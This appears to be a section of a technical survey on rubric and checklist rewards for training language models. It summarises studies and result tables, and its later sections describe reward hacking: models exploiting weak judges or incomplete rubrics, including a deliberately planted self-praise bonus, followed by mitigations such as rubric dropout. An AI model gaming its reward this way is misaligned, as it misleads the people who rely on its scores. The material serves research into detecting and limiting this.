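### Rubrics and checklists as training rewards

In evaluation, a judge makes a mistake when an answer happens to trigger one. During training, the model produces many thousands of answers and repeats whatever scores well, which pushes the model toward answers that exploit any flaw in the judge.

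Rubrics can still be useful rewards. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with different rewards and tested it on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
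| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

In the rubric conditions, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. Much of the gain came from the reference answer alone, and turning it into a rubric added 4.2 points. The weakest rubric reward scored 32.0%, barely above the 31.7% from scoring with a reference answer, although Gunjal and colleagues call the difference significant. HealthBench itself grades with rubrics, which favours models trained on rubrics, but these models also improved on GPQA.

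None of these baselines was a reward model trained on pairwise preferences. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares checklists with such models. A large Qwen model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 user instructions after seeing answers of varying quality. It then scored answers on every item, with help from code where a program could check the item. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher total was marked as preferred, and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, learned from those pairs. This method also combines rubrics with pairwise comparison, by turning rubric scores into pairwise preferences.

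| Test | Before training | Checklist | Same judge, no checklist | Skywork reward model | ArmoRM reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict | 72.5 | 72.6 | 68.9 | 68.0 | 70.2 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 75.3 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 |
| Arena-Hard, corrected for style | 42.8 | 48.4 | 44.4 | 50.3 | 46.4 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 36.2 | 37.1 | 33.4 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

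The table only partly supports the title. Checklists scored highest on the first three tests, which count how many explicit requirements an answer meets, but Skywork scored highest on the last two, in which an LLM judge compares answers to ordinary requests. Each kind of reward did best on tests that resemble it. The "no checklist" column is better evidence for checklists, because the same model did the judging with and without the checklist, and adding it improved every result.

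In early runs, the model still sometimes took a shortcut by writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. Viswanathan and colleagues responded by adding an item to every checklist that required the answer to address the request directly, without unnecessary material.

### How models exploit a fixed rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of exploitation. In one, the judge gives credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet. In the other, the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric leaves out something important.

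To measure the first kind, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 whether the answers met the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit. The table shows how much of the new credit all three rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
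|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, the model was mostly learning from the weak judge how to earn undeserved credit. Both judges gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or merely covered the right general topic. A model training on the fever rubric might learn to write "watch for the usual warning signs" if the judge accepted that as a list. Splitting compound criteria should prevent some of these mistakes.

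A stronger judge can't fix an incomplete rubric. The three frontier models also compared the original medical model's answers with those of the version trained with the stronger judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality.

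A preference for length can't explain the second verdict, since the trained model's answers were longer. Asking the judges to rate conciseness may have made them less tolerant of long answers, and no human experts took part. But the rubrics make the result plausible. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depended on whether it was correct or left something out. HealthBench has a similar but milder imbalance (76% to 22.5%), so a higher HealthBench score after rubric training, as in the study by Gunjal and colleagues, doesn't prove that the answers are better overall. This imbalance may also explain why removing the criteria about mistakes made no difference to their results.

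Two later studies found the same pattern. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On HealthBench's hard questions, the training judge's scores kept rising, reaching 72%, while the scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. On science questions, Sonnet's scores fell more than 20 points from their peak.

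Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provide the clearest evidence of cause because they deliberately added the flaw, a judge's bonus for answers containing self-praise. A small Qwen model's HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after training without the bonus but fell to 36.1 after training with it. In two of their eight settings, which rewarded other habits, the model never exploited the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model rarely produced those habits by chance, so training had little to reinforce.

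### Limiting the damage

Changing the rubric during training makes it harder to exploit. OnlineRubrics does this by adding criteria. *Rubric Dropout* instead ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for every answer to a prompt so that the scores remain comparable. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect, because if two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together worked better.

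Dropping half the criteria raised the 8B model's average science score over the last 200 steps from 50.4% to 57.4%, and its medical score from 28.2% to 30.1%. But without dropout, the same model had peaked earlier in training at 67.5% in science and 31.2% in medicine, so stopping near the peak would have helped more than dropout did, though finding the peak requires regular checks by a judge that isn't providing the reward.

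Replacing the rubric between rounds has a similar purpose. After its first round of training, the paper-writing model in the study by Li and colleagues scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on. On the second set of rubrics, which targeted its remaining faults, its score had fallen from 10.4 before any training to 7.0. A second round of training brought that score back to 10.4.

An independent judge using the same rubric still can't detect losses in qualities the rubric omits. Comparing the trained model with the original, without a rubric, can reveal these losses, as it did for Mahmoud and colleagues, but an LLM judge may miss them. Wang and colleagues trained a model on instruction-following tasks with a bonus for self-praise. It scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 after training without the bonus. Yet it scored higher on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge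 compares answers in pairs, with 10.5 against 8.5. Human experts should therefore make some of the comparisons between the trained and original models.
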